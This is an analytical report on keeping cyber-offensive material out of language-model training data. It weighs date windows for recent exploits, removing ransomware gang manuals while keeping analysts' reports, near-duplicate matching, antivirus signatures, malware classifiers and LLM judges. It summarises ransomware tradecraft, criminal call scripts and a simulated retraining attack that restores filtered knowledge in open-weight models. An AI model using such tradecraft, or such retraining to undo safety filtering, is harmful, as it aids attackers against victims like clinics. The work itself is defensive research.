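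The developer could also restore the withheld material later, which is easy if it stores the removed documents with their dates. If a successor model's cutoff is a year later, its window would be later too, so exploits withheld from the first model would return automatically. This limits the loss to defenders, but it doesn't help them when they most need it. For example, a tester checking whether the clinics have installed last month's patch needs a model that understands the flaw now.

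All these variants need the date of the flaw. An exploit that includes its CVE identifier is easy to date, but Dang and colleagues found that most public reports don't include one. The developer could match those reports to CVE descriptions, much as researchers match CVEs to patches, and accept some errors. Or it could use the document's own date and remove every exploit published during the window. This would catch nearly all the targeted exploits, since few appear long before their flaw becomes public, but it would also remove new tutorials on old flaws. Either way, the filter still has to distinguish exploits from harmless demonstrations.

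### When the model can search the web

Web search gives a model immediate access to new exploits, including those for flaws disclosed after its training cutoff. No training filter can affect exploits for these later flaws, which made up half of the exposure in the example. Search therefore restores what the filter withheld and adds the later exploits, which are more dangerous.

A little of the benefit remains. A criminal using a downloaded model has to connect it to a search tool, find the right page and recognise a fake, which may stop a beginner. Training on many recent exploits might also teach a model techniques that it wouldn't pick up from reading one page. But the filter leaves older exploits in the training data, which teach most of the same techniques, and the strongest models in Lee and Brumley's tests could trigger flaws when given only the patch.

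A company that runs its own model could apply the window to search results instead. The rule would then depend on a flaw's age on the day of the request, so it would cover flaws disclosed last week. The company could give approved testers full results and lift the restriction when the window passes, without retraining the model. Nobody can enforce such a rule on an open-weight model, because its user controls the search tool.

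Web search also reduces the harm to defenders, who can give the model a recent exploit and ask about it. To measure the remaining effect on attackers and defenders, a developer could repeat the experiment proposed for leaked malware, using web search in place of the leaked files. If the filtered and unfiltered models scored about the same with search on, temporarily withholding the details would make almost no difference to anyone who can go online.

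### Undisclosed flaws and recent exploits by the three tests

Silent fixes, which patch a vulnerability without announcing it, are a bad target for filtering. Detectors miss some of them and probably flag many harmless commits. Training on these fixes adds very little hazard because the code stays public, and defenders need models that can recognise them. It makes sense to filter private reports and conversations about embargoed flaws, because the AI developer knows where they came from, they may contain something an attacker can't find elsewhere, and hardly any defender relies on a model having memorised them.

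Filtering out exploits for recently disclosed flaws is less useful than the worked example suggests. A developer can reliably date only some of these exploits. Experienced attackers often use a flaw before its patch or soon after, so the filter would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, and web search would remove most of that effect. The filter would also temporarily make the model less useful to people checking recent patches.

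The case for withholding vulnerability details is strongest when the model is open-weight and the affected products are patched slowly, as network equipment is. A developer who already filters training data against a list of complete exploit chains could add recent chains for such equipment with little harm to security testers. Withholding all vulnerability details for 12 months would remove far more material and hinder few attackers.

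## Can criminal manuals be removed while the reports that analyse them are kept?

An exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch, but much of what an intruder does after getting in doesn't depend on an unpatched flaw. In a ransomware attack, the intruder has to learn how the network is arranged, get administrator rights, find the backups, and put the ransomware on as many computers as possible. Some gangs write manuals, or playbooks, that explain these steps to their affiliates. A narrow filter would remove the manuals and keep threat-intelligence reports, which cover the same steps and often quote the manuals.

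### What the gangs wrote

On 5 August 2021 a former affiliate of Conti posted the gang's training documents on a Russian-language forum. Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents* says that Conti used them to introduce new affiliates to the work, and that the leak also included a copy of Cobalt Strike. According to Threatpost, the former affiliate complained that he had received only $1,500. Talos, Cisco's threat research team, reports that he later said he leaked the documents because he wanted people to understand Conti better. He claimed to have held back the more private material, so the public set may be incomplete.

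Conti's internal chats and source code came out on 27 February 2022. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) attribute the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher responding to Russia's invasion. They count 168,624 messages from one chat server and 88,110 from another, the earliest from June 2020.

Some of Conti's members moved to a new gang, Black Basta, whose chats leaked on 11 February 2025. *Black Basta exposed* (Dissent, 2025) cites the security company Intel 471, which counted 197,000 messages from 80 chatrooms. According to SecurityWeek, the leaker suggested in a note that the gang had gone too far by attacking Russian banks.

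Later leaks contain more about business than technique. *Inside LockBit* (2025) draws on the gang's leaked management panel, including 51 negotiations with victims. In March 2026 an affiliate of The Gentlemen exposed details of that gang's operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Exposes Details of 'The Gentlemen' Operation*.

In October 2026 somebody published files from the Silent Ransom Group, also called Luna Moth, which steals data and demands money to keep it private. Infosecurity Magazine's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* describes scripts for callers who pretend to be IT support, with advice on handling victims who become suspicious. While one member talks, another operates the victim's computer through remote-access software. Martin (2026) warns in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law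 firms* that the archive mixes records of real extortion with abandoned plans, boasts and violent fantasies. The analysis firm Chainalysis linked cryptocurrency addresses in the archive to known extortions by the group, but would not vouch for the rest of the material.

### What analysts and police learned

Defenders used the Conti manual as soon as it leaked. That day, the researcher Vitali Kremez said it matched the attacks he was seeing and told network administrators to look for unauthorised remote-administration software. Curated Intelligence's *Community Feature* (2021) calls the manuals "somewhat invaluable" for defenders and links to a member's list of every technique in them. Talos compared the manual with intrusions its responders had handled, and found two tools they hadn't commonly seen in ransomware cases and a step that the manual's writers did by hand but real attackers usually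 automated.

The chats were most useful for following money. Gray and colleagues found 666 Bitcoin addresses in them and worked out what most were for by reading the ten messages before and after each one. Then they searched public transaction records for payments that had been split immediately into two round percentages, as happens when a gang shares a ransom with an affiliate. They found $83.9 million in likely ransoms that earlier public data had missed. Two cryptocurrency exchanges handled more than 90% of the payments the researchers identified, so those exchanges are an obvious place for police to ask for records.

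Technical details from the chats went out of date faster. Within days of the leak, Rapid7 (2022) found previously unknown control servers in the Conti chats, but only a few still seemed active.

It is less clear how much the police learned. In 2025 Germany's federal police named the man they believe led the TrickBot gang under the alias "Stern" (SecurityWeek). TrickBot also used Conti's ransomware, and someone called Stern gives instructions in the Conti chats. In January 2026 German police named Black Basta's alleged leader, and officers searched the homes of two suspected members in Ukraine (Paganini, 2026, *Ukraine–Germany operation targets Black Basta, Russian leader wanted*). But experts told CyberScoop that law enforcement and threat analysts already knew the leader's role (*Black Basta's alleged ringleader identified as authorities raid homes of other members*). The chats may mostly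 have confirmed what investigators suspected.

### How much does a manual add?

Talos thought someone with relatively little experience could compromise a large company's network by following the Conti manual. Dark Reading's *Translated Ransomware Playbook Gives Rare Insight into Gang's Operation* describes the manual as part of a knowledge base for low-level affiliates. If that is right, the manual itself is dangerous in a beginner's hands.

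The manual's contents are much less unusual. It draws on many public sources and relies heavily on an existing Russian guide to attacking Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's users and computers. The main tool it uses is Cobalt Strike, which has its own lawful guides. Other tools are ordinary Windows utilities that administrators use every day, and the manual recommends LinkedIn for finding employees likely to have privileged access.

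Conti's manual selected techniques and put them in order. A new affiliate who has read many tutorials still doesn't know which three tools to use first, or what to try when the second one fails. But the reports supply much of this guidance too. Curated Intelligence's member set out all the manual's techniques, and *Inside LockBit* reconstructs the routine that affiliates followed with victims. If a developer keeps such analyses, removing the manual takes little knowledge out of the model, but if it removes them as well, defenders lose the work that made the leaks useful.

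A developer could measure what a model still learns from the reports after the manual is removed by adapting the experiment proposed for leaked malware. The developer would train one small model on the reports alone and another on the reports and the manual, then compare their scores. The difference would probably be small.

The Luna Moth scripts add even less, because a model can write a friendly telephone call without criminal examples. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims, warns senior lawyers that the groups calling them use no sophisticated hacking. A filter trained on technical manuals would probably miss the scripts anyway, because they read like call-centre training.

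The chats contain few instructions. Gray and colleagues found that many messages were too short to understand on their own, and they needed a native Russian speaker who knew criminal slang. Protecting the people mentioned in the Luna Moth archive is a better reason to leave it out of a corpus. Martin describes members discussing how to follow senior lawyers and photograph a target's school-age child. A filter for personal data should remove such material, whatever the developer decides about hacking.

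### One report, part by part

Suppose the manual of the gang that attacked the dental clinics has leaked, and a security company publishes a 12,000-token report on the attack.

| Part | Tokens | Contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1,500 | The gang's names, earlier victims and quarrels | Keep |
| Account of the attack | 3,000 | How the gang got from the booking program to the backups | Keep |
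| Quotations | 500 | Translated lines from the manual, each with a comment | Keep |
| Reverse engineering | 2,000 | Fragments of the ransomware's code, explained | Keep |
| Indicators | 500 | File hashes and server addresses | Keep |
| Advice | 500 | A signature and a list of things to check | Keep |
| Appendix | 4,000 | A full translation of the manual | Remove |

The quotations are a criminal's own words, but the analyst's comments would make no sense without them. The code fragments show other analysts what the signature matches. Only the appendix would serve a criminal as a manual, and it may be more useful to him than the original. Talos published a complete English translation of the Conti documents because machine translations had garbled some passages. Defenders needed the clearer version, but a novice criminal who reads English would prefer it too.

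The indicators are also harmless, because a hash is effectively random and a model gains nothing from trying to predict it. In *Ignore Me But Don’t Replace Me*, Jang, Cui and colleagues studied which parts of security writing are worth learning from. They took RoBERTa, a small language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and continued its training on 34,000 articles from sites that publish for security experts. Then they tested how well it filled in hidden security terms.

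| Training on the articles | Correct, all terms | Correct, terms near hashes and similar strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| On everything, including hashes | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| With all hashes, addresses and similar items replaced by labels | 38.1% | 43.8% |
| On prose and web addresses, skipping hashes, plus a side task | 38.3% | 46.4% |

The side task was to recognise which strings were hashes, addresses and so on. In the last version, the model's input still included the hashes, CVE numbers and numerical internet addresses, but the model didn't have to predict them. It did have to predict web and email addresses, which people make up from words. An analyst can often tell from the wording that an address imitates a well-known company's site, and the results suggest that a model benefits from practice on such text. Nearly all the improvement came from the articles themselves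 rather than from the treatment of the strings. But replacing the strings with labels lowered the score by about two points in the surrounding passages, which analysts read most closely.

The strings could also help a filter tell reports from manuals. Jang and colleagues counted 2,651 hashes of one common type per million words in the expert articles, compared with about one in general web text. Defenders publish hashes so that others can search for the files, while a gang has little reason to list them in its own instructions. A page full of hashes is therefore probably analysis, although it could still include the appendix.

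### Filtering by source and by document

Jang and colleagues chose their articles by source, keeping 30 of 60 security sites. A developer could build a filter the same way with few resources, by keeping everything from a list of trusted publishers and removing copies of known manuals found elsewhere.

A list of trusted publishers has two weaknesses. It would easily miss people like the Curated Intelligence member, who put his analysis on GitHub rather than a company's site. It would also let in manuals, because trusted publishers host them too. Talos attached its translation as separate files, so a developer could exclude those files by address and keep the article. If a publisher puts the translation on the same page as the article, someone has to cut it out by hand, which is practical for the few famous manuals. Finding translations by matching text is less dependable, because two translations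 of the same Russian manual share few exact sentences.

A classifier that judges whole documents would have to keep or delete the manual and the clinic report together, and deleting them would lose the analysis, which is two-thirds of the text. Splitting documents into sections before classifying them would solve most of the problem in this example, because it would separate the appendix from the rest. It wouldn't help with a report that works through the manual line by line.

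### Filtering by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a finer method that hides individual words from training and keeps the rest of the document. They tested it on medicine rather than cybersecurity because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, aiming for a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology.

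Labelling single words is the hard part. The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to some kind of content. One language model described each feature and another judged which ones were medical, leaving 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens then counted if they activated at least one, and the labelling spread outwards until no more tokens qualified. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" therefore gets the label, not only "catheter".

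Running this procedure on a full corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier on them. The classifier reads text in both directions because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words around it. Its labels differed from the original ones about 11% of the time.

The researchers tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces the words, so the model never sees them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using one of these token filters, a filter on whole documents, or no filter.

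One study set filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

The advantage of token removal over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and were not noticeably worse in other subjects, except that the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. The token-filtered models also answered ordinary health questions correctly less often than the unfiltered one, a tenth as often by one figure in the paper and a twentieth by another.

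Rathi and Radford then simulated an attack by training the filtered models further on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning. At the largest size, restoring the model trained with token removal took 13 times as much text as restoring the unlearned one, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, but the share of the original training that an attacker has to repeat shrank as the models grew.

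Removing tokens didn't make the model harder to control. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused medical questions and ordinary requests at similar rates.

### From medicine to manuals

The table below shows how the methods would compare on the clinic report. The last row uses the 11% error rate from medicine for both the manual and the analysis.

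| Method | Manual removed (of 4,000 tokens) | Analysis removed (of 8,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source, whole page kept | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted source, appendix excluded by hand | 4,000 | 0 |
| Whole document deleted | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Token filter | 3,560 | 880 |

The token filter does well here, but 11% is probably too hopeful, because medicine and biology differ in subject and vocabulary, while a gang's manual and a report on it share both, and often whole sentences. The manual and the report differ in who wrote them and why. Features that respond to password theft would respond equally to an intruder's instruction and an analyst's description. Errors would therefore concentrate in the quotations, the code and the account of the attack. Rathi and Radford write that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

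They also found that even a slight increase in labelling errors, which they introduced on purpose, made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for this in a large enough model, but it lowers performance on everything else, including the security writing that the filter is supposed to protect.

Loss masking might suit reports better than removal. The model would still process a quoted line as context while learning from the analyst's comment on it, whereas removal would leave the comment without the line it refers to. However, an attacker could restore the filtered knowledge with less training text than after removal. Nobody seems to have tried either method on security reports.

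### What analysts would lose, and whether to filter

If a filter removed reports by mistake, the model would learn less about attackers' vocabulary and habits. Jang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Their final model, trained on a wider collection of security writing, scored 0.861 on a set of questions about malware reports, compared with 0.802 for the original RoBERTa. That improvement closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect score. At recognising events such as attacks in security news, it scored 0.585 against RoBERTa's 0.504. The gain came from news and CVE descriptions as well as reports, and RoBERTa is very small by today's standards, so a large model might learn more of this from general text. On the other hand, these tasks involve picking out facts, and predicting what an intruder is likely to do next takes more than that.

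Hospitals would notice if a filter removed reports that analyse criminal material. Fifteen days after the Black Basta chats leaked, Health-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta* (2025) listed for healthcare organisations the vulnerabilities, products and tools the gang had discussed. A classifier trained on criminal writing could easily flag a bulletin like that. A hospital administrator can still paste the bulletin into a model and ask about it, but the model will give better advice if it was trained on many others.

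A developer can reasonably remove known criminal manuals and their full translations using a short list, by URL where possible, and should keep the reports that analyse them whole, including quotations. Defenders would lose almost nothing, because the reports explain the manuals. The manuals add little hazard, since they mostly organise public knowledge and the reports preserve much of that organisation. Known manuals are easy to identify individually, but criminal manuals are hard to identify as a class. A classifier for criminal instructions in general would delete reports like Health-ISAC's, and a model could still learn most of the removed knowledge from the remaining security writing.

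## Can antivirus tools and malware classifiers find this material in a training corpus?

A developer can remove one famous manual by its web address. But known leaks, exploit chains and industrial malware add up to thousands of files, and people have copied many of them to other pages. To find the copies, the developer needs software that compares every document in the corpus with a list of known files, and to find unlisted material, software that recognises it by its content.

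### Matching documents against known leaks

The detector that needs the least compute hashes each document and looks up the result in a list of hashes of known files. It almost never flags the wrong document, but it misses a copy with even one extra blank line.

Near-duplicate matching catches such copies by measuring how much two documents overlap. Let *A* be the set of all pairs of neighbouring words in one document and *B* the same set for another. Their Jaccard similarity is

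J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of pairs that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in at least one. Take the sentences "the clinic paid the gang yesterday" and "the clinic paid the gang today". Each has five pairs. They share four, and there are six different pairs in all, so J = 4/6, or about 0.67. In a long file, one changed word hardly lowers the score.

Comparing a billion documents with a list of 5,000 files would take five trillion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. It gives every word pair a random number and records the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J. The developer repeats this with 100 different random numberings, sorts the 100 results into 20 groups of five, and fully compares two documents only if they agree on a whole group. That happens with probability

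1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰,

which is over 99.9% when J = 0.8, 47% when J = 0.5 and 5% when J = 0.3.

Developers already look for near-duplicates in very large collections, because repeated files waste training time. The Stack is a public collection of source code for training models. BigCode, an open research collaboration, reduced it from more than 6 terabytes to 2.7 by removing near-duplicates (*The Stack dedup*). To filter out known leaks, developers would mainly have to add the leaked files to such a search.

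Jaccard similarity works badly when a short file sits inside a long page. If a script with 1,000 word pairs appears in an article with 9,000 others, the similarity is only 0.1. Dividing the shared pairs by the script's pairs gives 1.0, which shows that the article contains the whole script. The developer then has to decide whether to cut out the script or delete the article. The list also needs cleaning, because leaks such as Babuk's contain open-source components that ordinary software uses too.

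Criminals often reuse code, which helps this method. *MASCOT* (2025), a collection of malware source code, notes that forks of a malware project often contain variants of it. Li, S and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT-Android*, built a similar collection for Android phones and found 28.4% of its 1,093 specimens through forks, compared with 12.2% for the Windows malware in the older collection. They kept only forks that changed what the program does, and some of those may have changed too much for simple matching. To trace reuse, they used a tool that removes comments and standardises names before comparing code. This takes more computing but finds copies that differ only on the surface. None of these methods would connect a leak with a version rewritten in another programming language.

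### Signatures, and why a quotation can trigger one

A signature describes part of a file, so it can match files that nobody has seen before. Many analysts write signatures in a format called YARA. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or sequences of bytes and sets a condition, such as "at least three of these, in a Windows program smaller than two megabytes".

Antivirus companies write most signatures for compiled programs, since those are what infect their customers. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions, drops the comments and usually most of the names, and may change the order of the steps, so a signature for the compiled bytes can't match the source code. A rule that applies only to Windows programs skips every text file. Many security products also run suspicious programs in isolation and watch what they do, but source code does nothing until somebody compiles or runs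 it.

Some signatures work on text. The wording of a ransom note survives compiling, so a rule that looks for it can match both the program and its source code. Criminals also distribute some malware as scripts, which are already text. But a signature that matches text will also match documents that quote it.

The EICAR test string, a harmless example, is a line of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus so that customers can check whether their scanner works. Under that agreement, a scanner should react only if the string comes at the start of a file that contains practically nothing else. Without this condition, a scanner would flag every textbook and help page that quotes the line. Many signatures for real malware either have no such condition or have one that stops them from matching text at all. Filtering a corpus with unrestricted text signatures could therefore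 remove published YARA rules and articles like SentinelOne's on Babuk, which quote the text that the signatures match.

*The Stack* (2022) warned users that nobody had fully checked its dataset for malware. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that a detection tool on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the dataset, then identified 654 unsafe files, and that the developers removed them. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site checks every uploaded file with ClamAV, a free antivirus program.

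For a much larger successor, the developers ran ClamAV themselves with additional signatures, excluding signatures with a high risk of false alarms. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that they removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or one in 11,000. That count doesn't measure how many of the removed files were malware or how much malware remained.

In a forum post (Enrico, *Trojan in common_voice dataset?*), a user reports that Hugging Face had marked parts of another code dataset as unsafe. One file triggered a signature for a Windows trojan, although the dataset stored its contents as text that couldn't run. The signature's name refers to shellcode, the small piece of machine code that an exploit runs on its target. Exploits often include shellcode written out as characters, and so do harmless proofs of concept. The scanner may therefore have correctly detected shellcode, but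 a match like this isn't enough for a narrow filter to distinguish exploits from harmless proofs of concept.

Scanning training data for malicious code has not become routine. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, finds no widely adopted standard that requires dataset makers to do it. The third version of The Stack, with about 4.9 trillion tokens, may include malicious code, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

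### Classifiers that read the label

A machine-learning classifier can find malware that isn't on any list. Rokon, Islam and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt on GitHub in *SourceFinder*. They searched with 137 keywords, such as "ransomware" and the names of malware families, and collected 97,375 repositories. Their classifier counted how often 550 revealing words appeared in each repository's title, description, topic labels, file names and README (its introductory text), without analyzing the code.

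Three computer scientists labelled a sample of repositories, and the researchers kept the 879 on which all three agreed. The classifier had 89% precision and 86% recall on these. It flagged 8,644 repositories in the full collection, of which 7,504 were mostly source code.

These figures are hard to reconcile. About 36% of the labelled repositories were malware. If that share was typical, the classifier should have flagged roughly a third of the full collection, but it flagged only 9%, so it must have missed most of the malware. If malware was actually rare in the full collection, precision must have been lower than in the test. The classifier wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless repositories in the test, and at that rate only about 35% of the 8,644 it flagged would be malware.

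A later check also suggests that fewer than 89% of SourceFinder's finds were really malware. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, went through 870 of its Java, PHP and Go repositories and kept 298 as malicious samples. They dropped some for reasons unrelated to accuracy, because the repository had disappeared or contained Android malware that their tool couldn't handle. They dropped others because they were harmless, or were spam without malicious code.

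Li and colleagues trained a newer classifier on README files alone, 8,772 from malware projects and 25,747 from ordinary software. It split the text into short runs of characters, which preserves clues such as formatting and emojis, and learned which runs are typical of malware. It was 96.28% accurate and wrongly flagged 1.06% of the harmless files. These figures imply precision of about 97% and recall of about 88%.

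They then tried the classifier on a week of new GitHub activity. It flagged 83 repositories as Android malware, and nine of them were harmless. Some of the nine had README files that were in Korean or Portuguese, or were only a few words long. The classifier gives each decision a confidence score, and none of the nine scored above 0.38, so ignoring decisions below 0.5 would have avoided these mistakes. In the earlier tests, that threshold left 11.67% of the files undecided, and a threshold of 1.0 left 42.74%.

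Rokon and colleagues say that their method finds only repositories that "want to be found", so it would miss the clinics' ransomware if somebody posted it as "project2" with no description. The ordinary software used to train the README classifier came from app catalogues and package registries, so the test doesn't show how often the classifier would confuse malware with a defender's analysis of it. A training corpus may also store each file separately, without the README that the classifier needs.

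Li and colleagues classified the code itself with about 90% accuracy, using 606 malicious and 606 harmless Android programs. Removing comments and the names of functions and variables made almost no difference, and removing the list of outside libraries that a program uses lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read code and describe what it does, which should help when nobody has labelled the file. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, the study of supposedly educational repositories, used ChatGPT for this. It reports labelling 9,294 repositories as malicious, with 85% precision in a manual check of 100 of them.

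Zhao and colleagues built a more elaborate system called MalTotal. It first finds the places where a program does something sensitive, such as running a system command, opening a network connection or changing files. It then collects the code connected to each place, gives only these excerpts to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and asks it to judge the programmer's intent. The excerpts matter for accuracy as well as cost. In a preliminary test on 250 malicious projects, the model missed 4.1% when given whole projects, and a quarter of the projects were too long for it to read. With short excerpts chosen by hand, it missed 0.5%.

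On test sets in five programming languages, MalTotal's precision ranged from 93.3% to 98.5% and its recall from 87.5% to 96.9%. It misclassified some tools for system administration and automated testing, which legitimately do many of the things malware does.

The researchers also ran it on about 120,000 GitHub repositories that another project had selected for suspicious signs of popularity. It flagged 1,553, of which the researchers confirmed 564 as malicious and set aside 487 because their owners described them as security research. A narrow filter has to classify those 487 correctly, and a model can't do that by looking at what the code does.

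The run cost $338 for more than 7.3 million files. At the same rate, checking the 654 million files of The Stack's second version would cost about $30,000, which is little compared with the price of training a large model. But the method relies on recognising sensitive operations in code, so it wouldn't reduce the cost of reading manuals, articles and forum posts.

Simpler use of language models gives uneven results. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, gave 13 models 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, with five styles of instruction and up to three settings for how random the answers should be. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

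F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51% of the combinations of model, instruction and setting, most of the files they flagged were harmless. With the same instructions, one model scored 0 at one level of randomness and 1.0 at another.

Even the best result, GPT-4.1's average of 0.99, is weak evidence that it would work as a filter. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless files would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on 93 of them, so a perfect result on that many files couldn't rule out a 3% false positive rate. At that rate, a filter would wrongly remove 30 million of every billion harmless documents.

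### When one document in 100,000 is the target

The share of target documents in a corpus affects precision as much as the detector does. If *π* is that share, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In the earlier example of 10,000 target documents in a billion, π is one in 100,000. At 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector catches 9,000 target documents and wrongly flags about a million others, so its precision is 0.9%.

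*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a detector set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Over 37 days, it checked 91,949 packages uploaded to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, a precision of 53%. That was good enough for people to review the results, whereas PyPI had abandoned an earlier scanning trial because of false alarms. But about one package in 1,000 was known to be malicious, 100 times the share in the example. At the example's share, precision would fall to around 1%.

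| Detector | Precision on a prepared test set | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|
| SourceFinder (Rokon and colleagues) | 89% | About 35%, if malware was rare |
| README classifier (Li and colleagues) | About 97% | 89% of 83 flagged repositories |
| MalTotal (Zhao and colleagues) | 93–99% | 36% of 1,553 flagged repositories |
| Package detector (Montaruli and colleagues) | – | 53% over 37 days |

All the results in the last column benefited from preselection, by keywords, by suspicious popularity or by looking only at new packages. A detector run on an entire corpus would not have this advantage.

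A second detector can remove most of the false positives. Suppose it checks only the documents that the first one flagged, and also has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it confirms 8,100 target documents and only about 1,000 others. Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. Because the second detector reads only about 0.1% of the corpus, it can cost up to roughly a thousand times as much per document before the total bill doubles. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* also used a cheap filter before a more expensive one, for biological material.

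The two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The first detector's mistakes will probably be concentrated in security writing, which the second is likely to misclassify too. If the second detector wrongly confirms 10% of the million documents instead of 0.1%, the filter removes 100,000 harmless documents and its precision is 7.5%.

This also affects how much people can check. If the mistakes were independent, 9,100 documents would remain. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need about 760 hours, or 19 working weeks, which any large developer could manage. If 108,100 documents remained, reviewing them would take about 9,000 hours.

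A developer should therefore measure the second detector's false positive rate on harmless documents that the first one flagged, not on random web pages. The first detector's rate is harder to measure. To reach even 50% precision by itself at 90% recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 111,000. Confirming a rate that low would require testing it on more than 300,000 labelled harmless documents with no false positives. None of the test sets in these studies is close to that size.

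### Anthropic's filter for weapons material

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested single and combined detectors by training models on the filtered data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks, but they faced the same choice between detectors that need less compute and detectors that need more.

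| Classifier | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Measures how densely a document mentions dangerous substances and similar names | Lowest |
| FastText | Learns from words and word pairs in labelled documents | Very low |
| Fine-tuned model | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following a written definition of harmful content | High |
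| Holdout loss | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in weapons material predict the document | High |

The last method flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better than the ordinary model does, which suggests that the document resembles weapons material.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It produced harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A version without refusal training produced harmful ones by answering weapons-related questions from the WMDP benchmark. The prompted model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the fine-tuned model. They also tried two additions: a second check by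 the prompted model and a parallel search for dangerous names.

For each filter, Chen and colleagues trained one model on the filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. Adding the name search brought no consistent improvement. The two-step filter with the prompted model failed, because the model trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The prompted model was the better classifier on the synthetic test, but it made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a written definition may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labelled examples do.

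A second check can only put documents back into the training data, so it does harm whenever it clears something dangerous. The synthetic test probably made this error look rarer than it would be in practice. One model wrote all the documents, and the harmful and harmless ones answered different questions, which made them easier to separate than a gang's manual and an analyst's report. The calculation for two independent detectors has the same weakness, since it assumes that both are as accurate on the documents that reach them as they were in testing.

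The fine-tuned model alone worked better. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing at random would give 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, prose or code. They also read samples of the removed documents and found that these contained the intended material. That is good evidence of precision but little evidence of recall, and two-thirds of the measured advantage remained. The unfiltered model knew little, so the experiment can't show how the filter would affect a model that scored far above chance.

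The result for code offers only limited reassurance about a cyber filter, because text on chemical weapons is easy to separate from ordinary programs. The related subjects most at risk in that case were chemistry and biology. The subjects closest to a cyber filter's target are secure programming, system administration and malware analysis, and much of the target is itself code. A developer would have to measure losses in those subjects.

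Testing a cyber filter on real documents would avoid the mistake that the synthetic test allowed. The developer could estimate precision by having security analysts read a random sample of what the filter removed. To estimate recall, the analysts could collect leaked files and manuals from other sources, such as incident reports, find copies in the corpus, and calculate what share of them the filter had flagged. Most of these would be famous leaks, so recall would probably be lower for material the analysts hadn't collected.

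## How would analysts get the material that a filter removes?

A filter that removes a leaked ransomware builder from a model's training data leaves the builder on the internet. If an analyst finds ransomware on a dental clinic's computer and wants to know whether it came from that builder, she needs a copy of the builder. If she also wants help from a model, she needs a model that has learned such code or one that will read the files she gives it. Security researchers have long shared dangerous files under restrictions, and AI developers could adopt some of their rules.

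### Collections of live malware

VirusTotal scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and keeps copies. Only paying users can download the copies, according to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so many analysts depend on an employer for access. In a talk published by SentinelOne, the analyst Silas Cutler said he started a free collection because he had been terrified of losing VirusTotal when he left a job. Others warned him that people who had uploaded files by accident would send him many removal requests. He got one in ten years, though this doesn't show whether anyone misused the downloads.

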